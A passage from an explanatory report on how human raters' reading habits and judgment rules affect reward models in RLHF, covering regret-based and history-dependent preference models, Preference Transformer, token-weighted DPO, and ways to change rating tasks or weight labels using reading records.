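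### Preference models without a plain sum

Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents have tried replacing the sum. Their raters usually compare short clips of behaviour, and the standard model assumes that raters add up the rewards earned in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge clips by regret, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible:

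$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \left[\text{rewards in the clip} + V(\text{end})\right]$$

$V$ is the highest total reward the agent could still earn from a given position. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, and one clip shows two steps towards the goal while another shows two steps away from it. Both clips total −2, so a model based on the sum predicts that each will get 50% of choices. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model predicts that 98% of choices will favour the first clip.

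The researchers tested both models on 1,812 choices by 50 people who had learned the rules of a delivery-van game and then compared clips of it. The average prediction penalty was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for the sum and 0.69 for guessing. These penalties correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people made. Regret described people's choices better than the sum did, but it left most of the uncertainty in them unexplained. Its advantage was also larger with small training sets than with large ones, where both models led to near-optimal driving.

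Regret would matter for judgments of unfinished responses because it includes how good the response could still become. It assumes the best possible continuation, while prefix value averages over likely ones. For two complete responses to the same prompt, regret and the sum of rewards make the same predictions, because the responses have the same starting point and neither can gain further reward. Ordinary preference labels therefore can't distinguish raters who use regret from raters who use the sum.

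A follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), examines what happens if people judge by regret but developers assume they judge by the sum of rewards. The learned "reward" for each action then measures how much worse that action is than the best one available. Training on it can still produce the best behaviour if the best action in every situation scores 0, but errors in the learned values can prevent this. The researchers suggest interpreting chatbots' reward models in the same way, with each response as one move in a conversation. A response's score would then include its effect on later turns.

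Another alternative is to let rewards depend on what came before. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, add a hidden state $h$ that changes with each step $x$:

$$G = \sum_t R(x_t, h_t), \qquad h_t = \delta(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $G$ is the overall judgment, $R$ is the reward for a step, and $\delta$ is the rule for updating the hidden state. The state could be a fact about the game, such as whether the player has picked up a key, or something about the rater, such as mood. It could also be the running opinion in Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model. The method recovered hidden states and rewards accurately, but only from computer-generated labels, so the results don't show that people judge this way.

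Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used human labels and added learned weights:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left( \sum_t w_t^A r_t^A - \sum_t w_t^B r_t^B \right)$$

Each reward $r_t$ depends on everything up to time $t$, and each weight $w_t$ depends on the entire clip, so a later event can change how much an earlier one counts. The table shows how well agents performed after training on rewards learned from the same human labels. The second column uses a network design from Early and colleagues, with equal weights. The last column instead shows agents trained on the tasks' real rewards.

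| Tasks | Plain sum | History-dependent, equal weights | Preference Transformer | Real reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four mazes | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The gains were large in the mazes and small for the robot arm. History-dependence alone helped little in the mazes, which suggests that the weights mattered, although the two models also used different kinds of network. The learned weights rose sharply at important moments, such as when the agent turned towards the goal or flipped over. But the researchers provided all the labels themselves. They fitted the weights to predict those labels and did not measure where anyone looked.

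Reward models for text already have much of this flexibility. They score the whole response at once, so they can learn that a sentence matters more near the top or that a later line spoils an earlier one. But because they give each response a single score, they can't learn that G's ending affects its comparison with F but not with E.

Researchers have also used token weights to train language models. *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives each token's term in the DPO sum its own weight. It estimates the weight by comparing the token's probability under two language models, one trained or prompted to favour good responses and the other to favour bad ones. The method outperformed DPO on tests of helpfulness, harmlessness and summarisation. The weights may well identify useful words, but they contain no information about which words a rater read.

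### Changing the rating task

The most direct remedy for unread endings is to ask raters a comprehension question about the last part of each response, as de Langis and colleagues suggest. If this raised the share of raters who finish from 40% to 80%, A's win rate in the earlier example would fall from 48% to 34%, closer to the 27% among raters who read to the end. Nobody has tested the idea on preference labels. The questions would take time, and raters who expect them might search the endings for facts instead of judging the advice. Agreement between raters would be a poor measure of whether the questions work, because in PreferRead it had no relation to how much people read.

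If a chatbot's users skip the ends of responses, labels from raters who skip them too may predict user satisfaction better than labels from raters who read everything. This argument for letting raters skim is weakest where a mistake, like a wrong dose in the last line of medical advice, could do harm.

Developers could also train raters or reword the question. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried both with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught ten people to judge clips by the sum of rewards and another ten to judge them by regret. Both groups' choices fitted the rule they had learned better than an untrained group's did. When other participants learned a rule and then moved to a different game, only the training on sums carried over. The researchers suspect that regret was too tiring to calculate, and the participants trained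 to use it did report more trouble concentrating. Rewording the question had a significant effect only in some settings.

Getting people to follow a rule more closely didn't always produce a better reward model. In the original game, training people to use regret improved the learned rewards, but training them to use sums led to comparatively poor performance. Raters might find a rule such as "read both endings before choosing" easier to follow because it is much simpler than calculating regret, but developers would need to check the resulting reward model as well as the raters' behaviour.

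Randomising which response raters read first keeps the order from consistently favouring one response, but it makes the better response's lead look smaller than it is. Suppose A is better by 1 point and raters add a point to whichever response they read first. A wins 88% of the time when they start with A and 50% when they start with B. With a random order, A wins 69% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.80 points instead of 1. Randomising the sides of the screen, as de Langis and colleagues did, gives less control over reading order because raters can start with either side. Neither method changes how much weight raters give to early and late passages within a response. Shuffling the passages would, but it only suits responses that make sense in any order, such as a list of separate tips.

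Raters could instead compare shorter units, such as one section at a time. They would be less likely to skip the ending, and a good final section would get its own label. Some developers already collect labels for steps in mathematical solutions. But comparing a pair of three-section responses would take three judgments, and a rater needs to read the earlier sections to understand the last one. Separate judgments also don't necessarily add up to an opinion of the whole. For example, a rater who judged the two halves of the basil-cutting advice separately would give each half a 0.

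### Using reading records in training

If developers record how much each rater read, they can give less weight to labels from partial readings. One way is to add a reliability factor $\beta$ to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left( \beta\,(r_A - r_B) \right)$$

A label given a low $\beta$ is weak evidence about the scores. In the example where 40% of raters read the second halves, if the developer sets $\beta$ to 1 for them and 0.2 for everyone else, the best-fitting gap rises from 0.08 to 0.77 points in B's favour, not far from the full readers' gap of 1 point.

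Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested weights of this kind, although they based them on the text instead of reading records. A language model estimated the probability $D$ that a cognitive bias had influenced each choice, and the method set

$$\beta = \sigma\left( k\,(\theta - D) \right)$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold and $k$ controls how sharply the weight falls. With $\theta = 0.5$ and $k = 10$, a label with a 20% chance of bias gets a weight of 0.95 and one with an 80% chance gets 0.05. The researchers simulated labels in which a biased answer beat the correct one three times out of four. Models trained with the weights chose the unbiased answer significantly more often than models trained without them. It is unclear whether the method would work as well on real raters, whose mistakes don't come from a list of known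 biases.

Another problem with reading records is that raters don't stop at random. Someone may read only a third of a response because it is obviously terrible, and that label could be among the most reliable in the dataset. Down-weighting such labels would make the reward model learn relatively more from close calls and less from clear failures. A rater may also read carefully in the morning and skim by the afternoon. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state distort labels and that the distortion persists through reward modelling. Weighting each label would handle such changes better than weighting each rater.

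Removing raters can change a dataset considerably. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) filtered out the most inconsistent annotators in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of filter therefore matters, but the changed verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate.

Chang and colleagues used records of how people read to predict which response they preferred, then trained eight small language models on the predictions. An AI judge scored the results from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from the text alone raised the average score by 0.12, and adding mouse records increased the gain to 0.35. Adding webcam data too reduced the gain to 0.19, perhaps because the gaze estimates were noisy. Training directly on people's stated preferences raised the score by only 0.11, but used a different training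 method.

Those results suggest that mouse movements contain useful information, but using them this way could make the problem of unread endings worse. The prediction model learned that people tend to prefer the response they read further. If someone stops reading a response just before its excellent ending, the model will count that against the response.

Developers could use the records more precisely by training the reward model on what each rater had read. A label from someone who stopped halfway would apply to the first halves of the two responses, and a label from someone who finished would apply to the complete responses. In the example, the model could then learn that A leads by 0.5 points halfway and trails by 1 at the end, and its scores for unfinished responses would be based on judgments of unfinished text. Lang and colleagues analyse a similar remedy, in which the developer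 models what the rater observed. In their proof-of-concept experiments, it could improve performance. But the developer also has to know what raters assumed about the part they didn't see, and in some cases several different sets of scores fit the feedback equally well. If no rater reads past a certain point, no method can recover judgments of the later text from the labels.
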